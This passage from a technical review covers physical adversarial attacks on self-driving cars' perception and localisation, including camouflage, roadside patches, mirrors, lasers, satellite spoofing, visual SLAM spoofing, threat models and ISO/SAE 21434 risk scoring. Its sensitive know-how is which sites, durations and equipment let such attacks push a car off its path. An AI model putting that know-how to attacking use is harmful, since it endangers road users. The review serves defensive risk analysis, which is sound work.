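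Outdoors, the pattern hid a full-size Audi from detection models in 51% of the cases in which they had detected it in normal paint. The attackers designed the pattern on one network and tested it on others without access to those networks' internal workings. They tested only detection, not how a car using these models would drive.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a car that biased the car's estimated position by an amount that changed with the viewing angle. To an approaching vehicle, the car therefore seemed to move towards that vehicle's path. In the two main traffic situations studied, the predicted path was wrong by about 3 m, and the approaching vehicle braked hard in 55.3% of cases with one processing pipeline and 62.2% with another.

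### What planning absorbs and what it passes on

A false track changes the driving only if it concerns an object that matters at that moment. *SoK* notes that the object has to be close to the victim and interacting with it. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a study of false data sent between cooperating vehicles, one attack failed because the tracker absorbed a very small shift almost entirely. Another failed because a phantom car cut in so far ahead that the planner did not react, and the victim kept its speed of 23 km/h. Other attempts caused braking or a collision at 12 to 14 km/h.

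End-to-end systems, in which one network turns images into a planned path, may have no separate tracker to smooth out errors, but their responses to patches differ widely. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a physical patch lowered one such planner's driving score by at most 3.3% across many recorded drives, while digital changes to the images did far more harm. On one recording, even the most resistant model lost 10.2% of its score. The patches on that recording mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or the wrong way.

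A patch that can react to the victim is more powerful than a fixed one. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the victim. The attacker changed the picture in response to the victim's driving, and led the victim to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker did not need to know the victim's planned route, but did need its driving network, or a similar one, to prepare the pictures. The attack also had to continue over many planning cycles, because the victim would otherwise return to its own route. Its duration makes this attack more like those on localisation than like a sticker on a sign.

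### The same weakness in LiDAR detection

LiDAR perception is also vulnerable to small changes. A car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, 40 m away, produces about 65 points in a LiDAR scan with measurements spaced 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically. For a 64-beam sensor, that is less than 0.1% of the 115,200 measurements in a full rotation. Because a detector must recognise the car from so few points, an attacker who can add or remove several dozen in the right place can change its decision. The same number of false points would barely affect a pose estimated from the whole scan.

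The mirror attacks show the same difference. Yahia and colleagues' stationary mirror was enough to make a car brake for a phantom obstacle, but the attack in *MirrorDrift* needed a moving mirror to shift a position estimate. The difference between perception and localisation therefore comes partly from the tasks themselves, whichever sensor the car uses.

A second survey titled *SoK*, by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes adversarial objects placed in the surroundings that interfered with LiDAR, camera and radar at the same time and so passed the checks between sensors. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined how adversarial objects affect automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and found that simple safeguards in the car's controllers could mitigate the failures without changing the LiDAR data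 or the perception model.

### Comparing like with like

| Attack | Altered area | Knowledge needed | Duration | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stop-sign patches (Wang and colleagues) | Part of a sign of about 0.5 m² | The detector | Most of the approach | None in simulation with hard braking |
| Screen on a car (Ma and colleagues) | About 0.28 m² | The detector and the tracker's pairing rule | 3 or 4 frames | Collision or needless stop in 77.5% of simulated runs |
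| Stereo pattern (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | One repeating pattern | How stereo cameras match images | 0.5 s | Emergency braking in a real driving setting |
| Car camouflage (Lyu and colleagues) | Whole surface of one car | A similar network | While the car is in view | Not tested |
| Screen on the car ahead (Sun and colleagues) | One screen | The driving network or a similar one | The whole route | Wrong destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes |
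| Swinging mirror (*MirrorDrift*) | 1.3 m² in the street | The route | Many scans | Not tested; position error of 3.5 to 6.0 m |
| Laser (*SLAMSpoof*) | Nothing in the street; about 80° of the scan | The route and its weak spots | Many scans | Not tested; position error of 2.8 to 8.4 m |
| Moving false wall (Tanaka and colleagues) | 20 to 31° of the view | The map and the car's position | About 50 s for a 4.9 m error | Car entered the opposite lane in simulation |

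The two groups overlap in physical size. Seen from 10 m, the monitor used in ControlLoc spans about 4° and the mirror about 5°. They differ in how much of the relevant data they alter. The monitor covers a good part of the object being detected, while the mirror at that distance covers too little of the scan to have much effect on the position estimate.

Attacks on perception and localisation differ more clearly in duration. ControlLoc's four frames take 0.13 seconds at 30 frames a second, and the stereo attack took half a second. The false wall needed most of a minute, and false satellite signals took about half a minute on average to move the position estimate off the road. Perception attacks can be this short because a planner must react to a sudden obstacle at once, whereas a localisation filter can reject a sudden jump in position.

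Many camera attacks require knowledge of the victim's neural network or one much like it, and the commercial sign tests show that these attacks can work poorly on other networks. Scan-matching programs are more alike, so an attacker needs to know less about the software but more about the street and the car's route.

The effects on driving are the hardest to compare. The mirror and laser experiments measured errors in a position estimate, usually without the satellite and wheel data that a car would have. This is more like counting missed signs in single frames than testing whether a car stops, and Wang and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that a car will fail to stop because it misses a sign in some frames. The camera evidence is also incomplete. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that most of the 48 perception studies they reviewed attacked one sensor at a time, and that real-world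 testing was limited.

If an error gets through, a false obstacle affects the car only while the car is near it, but a false position shifts the car's whole path until another measurement corrects it.

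## Does locating the car by camera bring back the camera's weaknesses?

Locating the car by camera does bring back the camera's weaknesses when a single neural network estimates the car's position and orientation directly from an image, although the clearest demonstration is a simulation with a very inaccurate network. Systems that match many image points and check their geometry are harder to mislead, because an attacker usually has to alter a large share of the matched points. A small object can still account for a large share, since a patterned board a metre wide can supply many points.

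Localisation may be harder to fool than perception because LiDAR scans are harder to falsify than images, or because localisation combines many measurements. Camera localisation helps to separate these explanations. Small changes should mislead every kind of camera localisation if the sensor is the cause, but only systems that do not check measurements against one another if the cause is how measurements are combined.

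### One image in, one pose out

In pose regression, a neural network takes one image and outputs the camera's position and orientation. *Adversarial Transfer of Pose Estimation Regression* (2020) divides such networks into an encoder, which extracts visual features, a localiser, which converts them into features related to location, and a regressor, which produces the pose. *RADA* (2021) trains a network of this kind with a loss that, for each image, is

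h = ‖t − t*‖₁ e^(−β) + β + ‖w − w*‖₁ e^(−γ) + γ.

Here t and w are the estimated position and orientation, t* and w* are the true ones, and the network learns β and γ to balance the two errors. *RADA* uses the gradient of this loss to create altered training images, which are meant to make localisation more robust in bad weather. An attacker could use the same gradient to cause errors. The network has no separate measurements for an outlier gate to check, so one part of the image can have a large effect on the estimated pose.

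Brand, Naeh and Teitelman (2022), in *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks*, used a billboard to attack a network that locates a car from camera images. They built a simulated city of about 1.4 by 1.1 km and trained the network on 90,000 images of its streets. The network's average position error was 30.4 m on 10,000 other images from the same streets. The billboard stood on the pavement before a junction and showed a pattern of 16 by 16 coloured cells. The paper does not give the billboard's size in metres.

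The researchers designed the billboard's pattern by trial and error, keeping most changes that made the estimated position fall further behind the true one. To steady the estimates, the navigation software fitted a straight line to the latest eight positions. It had to announce the turn while the car was in an approach zone before the junction. When the car entered the zone, the estimate was more than 17 m behind, and it had still not reached the zone when the car passed the last point for a safe turn. The car would therefore have driven straight on. With a black, white or random pattern on the billboard, the software recognised the zone in time. Compared with the black billboard, the attack moved the estimate back by up to 33 m.

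The 17 m lag is smaller than the network's ordinary average error, but it was harmful because the errors near the junction nearly all pointed backwards. Fitting a line to eight positions reduces independent random errors at the line's end by about a third, but it does not reduce an error that all eight share.

This is weak evidence about real cars. The network was trained and tested in the same artificial city, and an error of 30 m is more than a thousand times that of the LiDAR systems described earlier. Brand and colleagues inferred the missed turn from 40 images along the street, and no driving software steered the car. The localisation software also had no wheel or inertial data. The 33 m shift built up over the last 60 m before the junction, so the estimated position advanced at most about half as far as the car, a mismatch that a wheel sensor would have revealed.

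Another learned method, visual place recognition, finds the stored image most similar to the current one and uses its location. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, made faint changes to whole images, with full knowledge of the network. In one test, the paper's table shows the share of best matches within 25 m of the true place falling from 85.2% to 47.1%. The paper's text instead gives 36.9%, which the table lists for a shorter image code. Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, also made their changes digitally, so neither result shows what an object in the street could do.

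### Matching many points

Visual SLAM is SLAM based on camera images. The feature-based kind uses small distinctive spots, such as corners, whose 3D positions it works out from several images. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, describe how the widely used ORB-SLAM programs update the pose. The software first assumes that the camera has kept moving as before. It uses this prediction to calculate where each mapped point Mᵢ should appear in the new image, then looks nearby for a matching feature kᵢ. Finally, it adjusts the rotation R and translation t to minimise

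E(R, t) = Σᵢ ‖kᵢ − π(R Mᵢ + t)‖²,

where π converts a 3D point into its position in the image. This resembles ICP, with distances measured in pixels.

The software excludes outliers by searching for matches only within a set radius, normally 15 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and points 20 m away, shifting every feature by 15 pixels looks like a sideways movement of 15 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.30 m, or a rotation of just under one degree. The software also discards matched pairs whose apparent rotation differs from most others.

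Xu and colleagues conclude that an attacker must change most of the points to shift the pose much. If the points are scattered across the image, the attacker would need objects in many places, which they consider impractical. They therefore designed their attack, SLAMTricker, to find places along a known route where the points are clustered.

They tested it on ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM, a version designed to ignore moving objects. They used road recordings from the KITTI and 4Seasons datasets and indoor recordings from EuRoC and TUM. They then tried the attacks on a small robot running ORB-SLAM3.

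| Goal | Example on recorded data | Test on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the pose | A lorry with patterns on it moves slowly in front of a waiting car | A moving projected image shifted the estimate, and the robot hit a wall |
| Interrupt tracking | One object hides 7 of 16 matched points | A second robot blocked the view, and recovery took about 12 seconds |
| Corrupt the map | Two objects could hide 20 of 56 map points | Added objects stopped the robot from recognising its starting place |
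| Create a false loop closure | A lorry with patterns on it appears in two similar places | The robot's map showed it in the wrong part of a corridor |

The hidden shares, 44% and 36%, are below half because these attacks do not need false points to outnumber the correct ones. Removing 7 of 16 matches leaves 9, too few for reliable tracking, so the software searches the map again for the car's position (relocalisation).

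Xu and colleagues used lorries and vans on the recorded roads rather than small stickers, and a white van hid more than the planned 20 map points, leaving only 21 of 56. In the robot tests, a projected image shifted the pose and physical objects caused the other three kinds of failure, but the robot moved slowly and located itself by camera alone. To test higher speeds, the researchers removed frames from recordings instead of driving the robot faster. The paper counts successful attacks rather than giving position errors in metres, so its results are hard to compare with those of the LiDAR attacks.

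### How much of the view, and how many of the points?

Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) studied drones that navigate by visual SLAM and measured more directly how the effect depends on how much of the surroundings is altered. They played a moving pattern on a screen in front of a stationary simulated camera for 30 seconds and recorded how far ORB-SLAM3 estimated the camera had moved.

| Share of view covered by the screen | Noise pattern | Artistic pattern |
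|---|---|---|
| 81% | 114.9 m | 115.2 m |
| 66% | 96.8 m | 104.8 m |
| 54% | 81.0 m | 88.0 m |
| 46% | 12.7 m, tracking lost | 92.6 m |
| 39% | 18.3 m, tracking lost | 12.5 m, tracking lost |

The noise pattern lost most of its effect when the screen covered less than half the view, as expected from the majority argument. The artistic pattern still caused a large error at 46% coverage, possibly because it supplied a larger share of the usable points than of the view. With a real camera indoors, errors reached 252 m, but the screen was only about a metre away. One display would rarely fill so much of a car's view.

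Roadside patches are stronger evidence against the claim that an attacker must change much of the surroundings. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested five visual localisation programs by hiding repeating dots in advertisements and driving a real car past them. The largest patches were about 1 m square. On a rural road, ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 13.92 to 25.40 m. Because the dots look alike, the software mistook some of them for their neighbours.

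These programs use hand-crafted features and geometric checks, so a local attack can work on software without a learned network. But ORB-SLAM3 was already working badly without any attack, with an error of almost 14 m on a test stretch at most 80 m long. The attack made only a small physical change, but its effect depended on the surroundings. Chen, Wang and colleagues found larger errors where there was little texture, because the software then took more of its features from the patches. Patches half as wide did much less harm, even when several of them covered the same total area as a medium-sized one.

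### How a false loop closure spreads

A wrong pose estimated from one image may disappear when the next images arrive. A false loop closure can do more lasting damage, because the software wrongly registers that the car has returned to a known place and then changes the whole map to fit.

Suppose a car drives 100 m in a straight line, and the software stores the route as ten steps of 10 m. A false loop closure adds an eleventh measurement, which puts the end of the route at the start. If all eleven have equal weight, least squares minimises

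Σᵢ (dᵢ − 10)² + (Σᵢ dᵢ)²,

where dᵢ is the corrected length of step i. The result is 0.91 m for every step, so the estimated end moves from 100 m to 9.1 m from the start. The ten correct measurements do not outvote the false one, because each covers only its own step and none directly measures the distance between the two ends.

The attacker only has to make two places look similar enough to pass the loop test. In a 2022 survey also titled *SoK*, some of the SLAMTricker team added patterns and objects to a junction and a straight road elsewhere to make them look alike. ORB-SLAM2 found 34 matching points, accepted the loop and moved the vehicle's estimated position to the other road. Xu and colleagues later called such conspicuous patches impractical and looked for places that were already alike.

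*AEROS* (2021) describes two kinds of defence, which are to check a proposed loop before accepting it and to reduce its influence if it conflicts with the other measurements. In the example, the false loop requires every 10 m step to be wrong by about 9 m, which is a clear warning. The conflict is harder to resolve when several false loops agree. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, point out that similar-looking places tend to produce many false matches that are consistent with one another.

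A car that uses a fixed map does not rearrange it while driving, so this attack could not distort its map. The car could still mistake one place for a similar one when it starts up or has lost its position.

### Separating the sensor from the method

The camera results favour the second explanation, that how a system combines evidence matters more than which sensor it uses. One billboard made the pose network fail, while the geometric systems were most vulnerable where false or hidden points made up much of the evidence. GeoTransformer, a learned method for registering LiDAR scans, also fits this explanation, since hiding one region at a weak spot was enough to make it fail. The evidence is indirect because the studies also differ in accuracy, surroundings and attack method.

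Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, attacked a program that finds features with a neural network and then uses ORB-SLAM2's geometry. Adding faint noise to every image made the program lose track in about 76% of the frames of one recording, but in none of the frames of another. The geometry did not reliably protect the program from bad features. However, they did not apply the same noise to a version with hand-crafted features, so the result does not show how much of the weakness came from the network.

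Learned features are also not always more fragile than hand-crafted ones. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) tested seven systems under simulated weather and camera faults. In the heaviest rain, learned features could still be tracked after hand-crafted ones had failed. ORB-SLAM3, which uses hand-crafted features, was relatively more stable than two learned systems on the outdoor recordings, but it used two cameras while they each used one.

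A controlled experiment would compare four systems: a camera and a LiDAR, each tested with a network that outputs the pose directly and then with a geometric method. All four would need the same route, map, motion data and outlier gate on the finished pose, and similar accuracy without an attack. The attacker would need to know each system equally well and put equal effort into attacking each one. The researchers would have to alter the same object in the street each time and report the share of pixels, laser points and matched features affected, since these shares can differ greatly. Repeating the test with blank and random patterns would show how much of the error came from the attack's design. The method would be the likely cause if both networks failed after small changes and both geometric systems resisted them, while the sensor would be the likely cause if both camera systems failed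 and both LiDAR systems resisted.

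## What should a threat model for localisation assume?

A threat model for localisation should limit how much of the scan the attacker can alter, for how long, at how many places, and with what equipment and knowledge. Much research on the robustness of machine learning instead limits how far the attacker can change each input value, which gives misleading results for scan matching.

### Why the size of each change is the wrong limit

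In image recognition, a small limit ε on the change to each pixel is a proxy for stealth, because a person looking at the altered image should see nothing wrong. However, nobody looks at a car's point cloud while the car is driving. People can notice a mirror or a cloth beside the road, but an infrared laser can overwrite much of a scan with light that people can't see.

The size of the changes is also a poor guide to the harm they do. Suppose a car fixes its sideways position from 100 laser points on a wall, all with equal influence, and the outlier gate is 0.5 m. A lorry parked 10 m in front of the wall hides ten of the points, changing each of those measurements by 10 m. The gate discards them and the estimate barely moves. If an attacker instead shifts 70 of the points by 0.3 m in the same direction, the gate accepts them all and the estimate moves by 0.21 m.

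Robustness studies commonly measure a perturbation by its largest single change or by the square root of the summed squares. The lorry's perturbation is 33 times as large as the attack's by the first measure and about 13 times as large by the second. The share of points altered ranks them correctly, at 10% for the lorry and 70% for the attack, but it is still an incomplete measure because some points matter more than others and the effect has to last.

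### An attacker's budget

The table lists what each main attack on localisation requires. The row for poles comes from a calculation, and the others come from experiments or simulations.

| Attack | Change in the scan | Physical change | Sites and duration | Equipment | Knowledge | Risk of being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth (*DisorientLiDAR*) | One region at a weak spot; up to ten in simulation | One covered region; up to 90 m² in simulation | One site, while the car passes | Absorbing cloth | Route and a copy of the network | High |
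| Swinging mirror (*MirrorDrift*) | About 33° at the closest point | 1.3 m² | One site, many scans | Household mirror | Route | High, since somebody must move it |
| Laser (*SLAMSpoof*) | About 80° | Only the device | One site, many scans | Specialised laser | Route and LiDAR model | Low, but the device stands by the road |
| Moved poles | Six of ten landmarks | Six poles | One stretch, until somebody restores them | Means of moving street furniture | Which poles are on the map | High |
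| False satellite signals (Shen and colleagues) | None | None | Follows the car for about half a minute | Radio transmitter | The car's path and suitable attack settings | Low |
| False lane map (Miyu Sato and colleagues) | None | None | Every car with the map, until somebody corrects it | Access to the map supply | Map format and likely roads | Low |

An attacker who needs less of one resource usually needs more of another. The cloth had to cover only one region, at the weak spot, but the attacker needed a copy of the network. The laser changes no objects in the street but overwrites a large part of the view. A threat model that limits only the physical area an attacker can change would therefore miss the laser, the satellite signals and the false map.

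The entries for noticeability are partly guesswork. The 2022 *SoK* rated earlier attacks by cost, size, range, whether the victim could recognise them and whether the attacker had to be active during the attack. It put laser equipment above $1,000, while satellite-signal transmitters ranged from a pen-sized device for a few hundred dollars to simulators for tens of thousands. It judged that victims would be unlikely to notice either kind of signal. Objects placed to fool a LiDAR were recognisable, but the attacker could leave them unattended. The swinging mirror is also in plain view, and it needs an operator.

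The studies differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. The attacker in *MirrorDrift* knows the route but neither the LiDAR model nor the matching software. Both laser studies assume that the attacker also knows the LiDAR model, which Nagata and colleagues think its appearance or public documents would reveal. The Hunan team's attacker needs access to the actual network, which is plausible for an open-source platform but much less so for a company that keeps its software private.

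For a vehicle on a fixed route, a reasonable baseline is an attacker who has already driven the route with a LiDAR and knows which sensor the vehicle carries and roughly how it matches scans. This attacker can alter about 80° of the vehicle's view from one site while the vehicle is in range, but cannot read its live position estimate or reach its computers. Nagata and colleagues consider using several laser devices at once impractical, so one site is a fair limit for now. False satellite signals and map tampering need separate baselines, because neither depends on a site in the same way.

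The baseline should also state what the attacker wants. Moving a car into the next lane requires a controlled sideways error in its estimated position for several seconds, whereas stopping it may only require triggering an alarm.

### The right place and the wrong place

The location of an attack matters as much as the method. In the laser simulations, moving the device from random positions to the selected one raised the average error from about 1 m to more than 10 m. A crude change in a place where localisation is vulnerable can therefore cause a larger error than a carefully designed change on a street with houses along both sides.

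The attacker does not have to place the mirror very precisely at the chosen site. Nagata and colleagues simulated 100 placements that were up to half a metre and 5° away from the best one, and the localisation errors were still larger than with random placement. The mirror's angle mattered much less than its distance from the route.

The Hunan team ran a similar test on recorded drives, turning five simulated cloths up to 30° either way. At every angle, all three networks aligned fewer scans correctly than without an attack. Their highest success rates under attack were 59.6% for HRegNet (66.3% without it), 65.8% for D3Feat (72.9%), and 91.5% for GeoTransformer (94.4%). *DisorientLiDAR* calls the attack highly effective over this range. That is generous for GeoTransformer, which lost only about three percentage points at the angle where the attack was weakest.

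Fixed routes make this worse because the attacker can study the route beforehand and the vehicle keeps coming back. If a shuttle bus passes a weak spot 40 times a day and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one attempt will succeed on 87% of days. For a private car that passes once a day, the figure would be 5%. Real attempts at one site are not independent, since a badly placed mirror will probably fail every time, but the attacker can adjust it between passes.

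An attacker who doesn't care which taxi is affected can wait at a busy junction, even if the taxis have no fixed route. The threat model should therefore specify whether the target is one particular vehicle or any vehicle in a fleet.

### Rating three attacks under ISO/SAE 21434

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks, including newly discovered ones, and the standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to assess them. Under the standard, risk depends on ratings of an attack's impact and feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that feasibility is high if an attack takes little effort and very low if it takes a great deal.

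One of the standard's recommended methods scores five factors and adds them up. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, list the scores:

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 week 0, 1 month 1, 6 months 4, 3 years 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
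| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The next table applies these scores to three attacks meant to push a vehicle out of its lane. The first score in each cell is for a system like those in the published tests, on a known route, and the second is for a commercial car that combines several sensors with confidential software. All the scores are illustrative judgements.

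| Factor | Swinging mirror | Laser | False satellite signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| Expertise | 3 / 6 | 6 / 8 | 6 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 / 7 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 / 10 | 4 / 10 | 4 / 4 |
| Equipment | 0 / 0 | 4 / 7 | 4 / 4 |
| Total | 8 / 27 | 18 / 36 | 15 / 25 |
| Feasibility | High / very low | Medium / very low | Medium / very low |

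The mirror attack scores lowest against a test system because anyone can buy a mirror and the attacker needs no private information. Its total is 19 points higher against a commercial car, mostly because the attacker may have to learn how confidential software weighs the LiDAR against other sensors (7 points) and may have to wait for a moment when those sensors are weak (6 points). The satellite attack gains no points for waiting because its published version already requires waiting for a weak moment.

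A single judgement can change the feasibility ratings. If the analyst counts the fusion software as confidential and keeps every other score for the test system the same, the mirror attack drops from high to medium feasibility, the satellite signal attack from medium to low, and the laser attack from medium to very low. Shen and colleagues tested only public code, so how much an outsider needs to know about a closed system remains a guess.

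There is no separate score for how noticeable an attack is. One analyst can count the risk of a passer-by removing the mirror as a narrower window of opportunity, but another might leave it out. The totals also don't measure how likely an attack is, because they include no estimate of how many people would want to carry it out.

Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to disagree about such inputs and doubt that any scoring system can remove the uncertainty. They compared the standard's method with HEAVENS, a simpler scheme that ignores elapsed time and scores each of the other four factors from 0 to 3. The two methods gave the same feasibility rating for 189 of the 256 combinations of these scores and never differed by more than one level. Some of the agreement arises because they calculated the missing time score from the other four factors instead of setting it independently.

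For the test systems, HEAVENS gives the three attacks the same ratings as the other scheme. For the commercial car, it rates the mirror and satellite signal attacks as low instead of very low. This one-level difference is small compared with the difference between the two assumed targets, so describing the target carefully matters more than choosing between the schemes.

The assessment can also go out of date. Demolishing a building can leave a car's position poorly constrained on a street where it was once well constrained, even if the car itself hasn't changed. ISO/SAE 21434 does not spell out how to revise the assessment when the vehicle or its surroundings change.

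### How sensor errors reach the wheels

The 2025 *SoK* reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew a graph for each kind of attack, linking the first false measurement to its physical consequence. Each link depends on a condition. In a laser attack on localisation, a distorted scan leads to a false motion estimate, then a false position, and then a vehicle drifting off its path. The false motion estimate leads to a false position only if the LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion.

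The graphs also show how precisely the attacker controls an error and how reliably the error persists. To receive the survey's highest rating for continuity, an attack must succeed in at least 90% of frames.

Once a false position has survived the fusion, whether it causes harm depends less on circumstances than it does for many perception errors. A misread traffic sign or a wrong prediction of another car's path causes harm only in particular traffic situations, whereas a car that misjudges its own position can drive off the road with nobody else nearby. The error can also affect other software. In a test on a recorded drive, adding an error of less than 1 m to the car's pose made the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. The survey presents this as a single representative case, and the pose was altered in software rather than by attacking a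 sensor.

The graphs set out expert judgement, not measurements. Two specialists drew each one separately and then reconciled their versions. Fifteen other researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six points. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty, the part a threat model most needs.

Only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey had been tested against a system with sensor fusion. Many studies connect a few research programs and treat the result as a complete driving system. An attack that works on a prediction network alone may have no effect on a complete system such as Apollo, which smooths the tracks of other vehicles and may not predict the path of an object that is hardly moving.

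Khan, Islam and Hasan found similar habits in the 48 perception studies they reviewed. In 41 of them, the attack altered the sensor's input. Only seven studies attacked sensor fusion, and some of those still manipulated only one sensor. Just 15 included real-world tests. None examined damage that builds up over a long period, such as gradual corruption of the LiDAR's calibration. Researchers who recommended sensor fusion as a defence often had no evidence that it would stop the attack they had demonstrated.

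The review covers perception, so its figures apply only loosely to localisation. For instance, most of the LiDAR attacks it covers assume full knowledge of the victim's software, whereas the mirror and laser attacks on localisation need none. Studies in both fields often leave out other sensors, which probably makes many attacks look stronger than they would be on a complete car. However, FusionRipper shows that attackers can also exploit sensor fusion itself.

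An analyst should therefore test whether fusion protects localisation. This means identifying the sensor expected to contradict the false reading, then checking when that sensor is weak and whether the same attacker could also reach it. The 2025 survey lists joint attacks on satellite and inertial sensors among the threats that researchers have hardly explored. Anyone whose safety case relies on motion sensors to expose a laser attack should at least consider a joint attack.

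### Sabotage, roadworks and parked lorries

There appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately misleading the localisation of a self-driving car in commercial service. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles reported to the American road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but they do not break them down by cause. An attack on localisation could also be hard to recognise afterwards, because the car's records would show it in the centre of its lane.

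In 2023, protesters in San Francisco used a cruder method, immobilising driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They didn't need to understand the software or choose a weak spot. Someone who only wants to stop a car can do it with much less work than an attack with a mirror or a laser would take.

Sophisticated attacks on localisation seem unlikely because they take preparation, most of them require someone to be near the road, and a large cloth or a moving mirror is conspicuous. *DisorientLiDAR* sets its attack scenario on roads with few pedestrians.

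Even if attacks are unlikely, the conditions that expose the underlying weakness may be common. Laconte and colleagues note that parked cars, new buildings and outdated maps can cause large, consistent errors without any attacker. If a lorry blocks the crucial surface on one pass in a thousand, the shuttle with 40 passes a day will encounter this about once every 25 days.

Most such accidents do less harm than a designed attack of the same size, but roadworks are a worrying exception. When workers move a row of barriers 2 m sideways, every barrier shifts by the same amount, and landmarks must agree in this way to form a false majority. The barrels that misled Schaefer and colleagues' robot had moved in much the same way.

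Unintended map changes therefore belong in the same analysis as attacks, even if another team handles them. The two need different probabilities, because attackers look for places where localisation is weak, while construction sites appear regardless. Both can use the same simulations and often the same remedy. An attacker might also wait for a lorry to hide a building before starting, so treating the two as independent would underestimate the risk.

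### Cars with and without stored maps

The weaknesses of map matching affect only cars that use it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says it maps an area in detail before its cars operate there and compares the map with live sensor data to find each car's position. Tesla and the British company Wayve say their systems can drive without such maps. Nagata and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that every fully self-driving vehicle with a permit for California's public roads carried at least one LiDAR on its roof.

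If a car steers by the lanes it detects, a one-metre error in its estimated position does not by itself make it leave its lane. But if it also uses satellite positioning to follow a route, a false signal could send it down the wrong street. The 2025 survey lists both a wrong route and a departure from the road as outcomes of satellite spoofing, and which one applies depends on how the car uses its position.

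When a car drives without a stored map, more of the risk moves to perception. A misleading road marking can affect steering directly, and the attack may need to last only a moment. According to the 2025 survey, a single flashlight or patch beside the road can also corrupt the map the car builds as it drives, although the error may disappear once the car has passed.

Without a map, the car also loses LD3, which checks the lane the camera detects against the mapped lane. It must then use another sensor or its recent motion to detect a false marking.

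It is too early to say which design is safer under attack. The 2022 *SoK* and the 2025 survey both leave out systems in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions, so neither offers a comparison. An analyst can still match the threat model to the design. The main concern is a position error that lasts several seconds if the car has a stored map, and a brief error in what the car detects near its path if it doesn't.

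### Using site scores to plan routes

An operator can look for weak places on a route with the same methods an attacker would use. The vulnerability score in *SLAMSpoof* and the resilience calculation by Laconte and colleagues both run on recorded or simulated scans, so an operator can apply them to the whole route before carrying passengers. Keeping the results secret would offer little protection, since an attacker can drive the same public road with a LiDAR and calculate them too.

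Resilience is easier to relate to lane width, so an operator could use it to find the weak stretches, and then use the spoofing score to judge which of them a single laser could exploit.

Neither number establishes whether a place is safe. The spoofing score depends on how many points the sensor records, so an operator should use it to rank places along one route with one sensor, not copy a threshold from a published experiment. Both measures also describe the street as it was when the map was made. Repeating the calculation with the most important nearby building hidden would show whether one parked lorry could turn an acceptable place into a weak one.

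If a stretch of road scores badly, the simplest remedy is to choose another road. If there is none, the operator can add landmarks, or allow the vehicle through only when a second source of position data is working well. Slowing down gives the vehicle more time to stop before hitting something, but also keeps it beside a mirror or laser for longer.

The scores also show where to look for problems. *DisorientLiDAR* recommends that fleet operators check roadsides for suspicious hanging objects, and that the software raise an alert when points keep disappearing from important regions. Checking every wall and pole along a route would be expensive, so it is more practical to check only the few whose loss would make the position unsafe. These checks would catch a badly parked lorry as well as a cloth.
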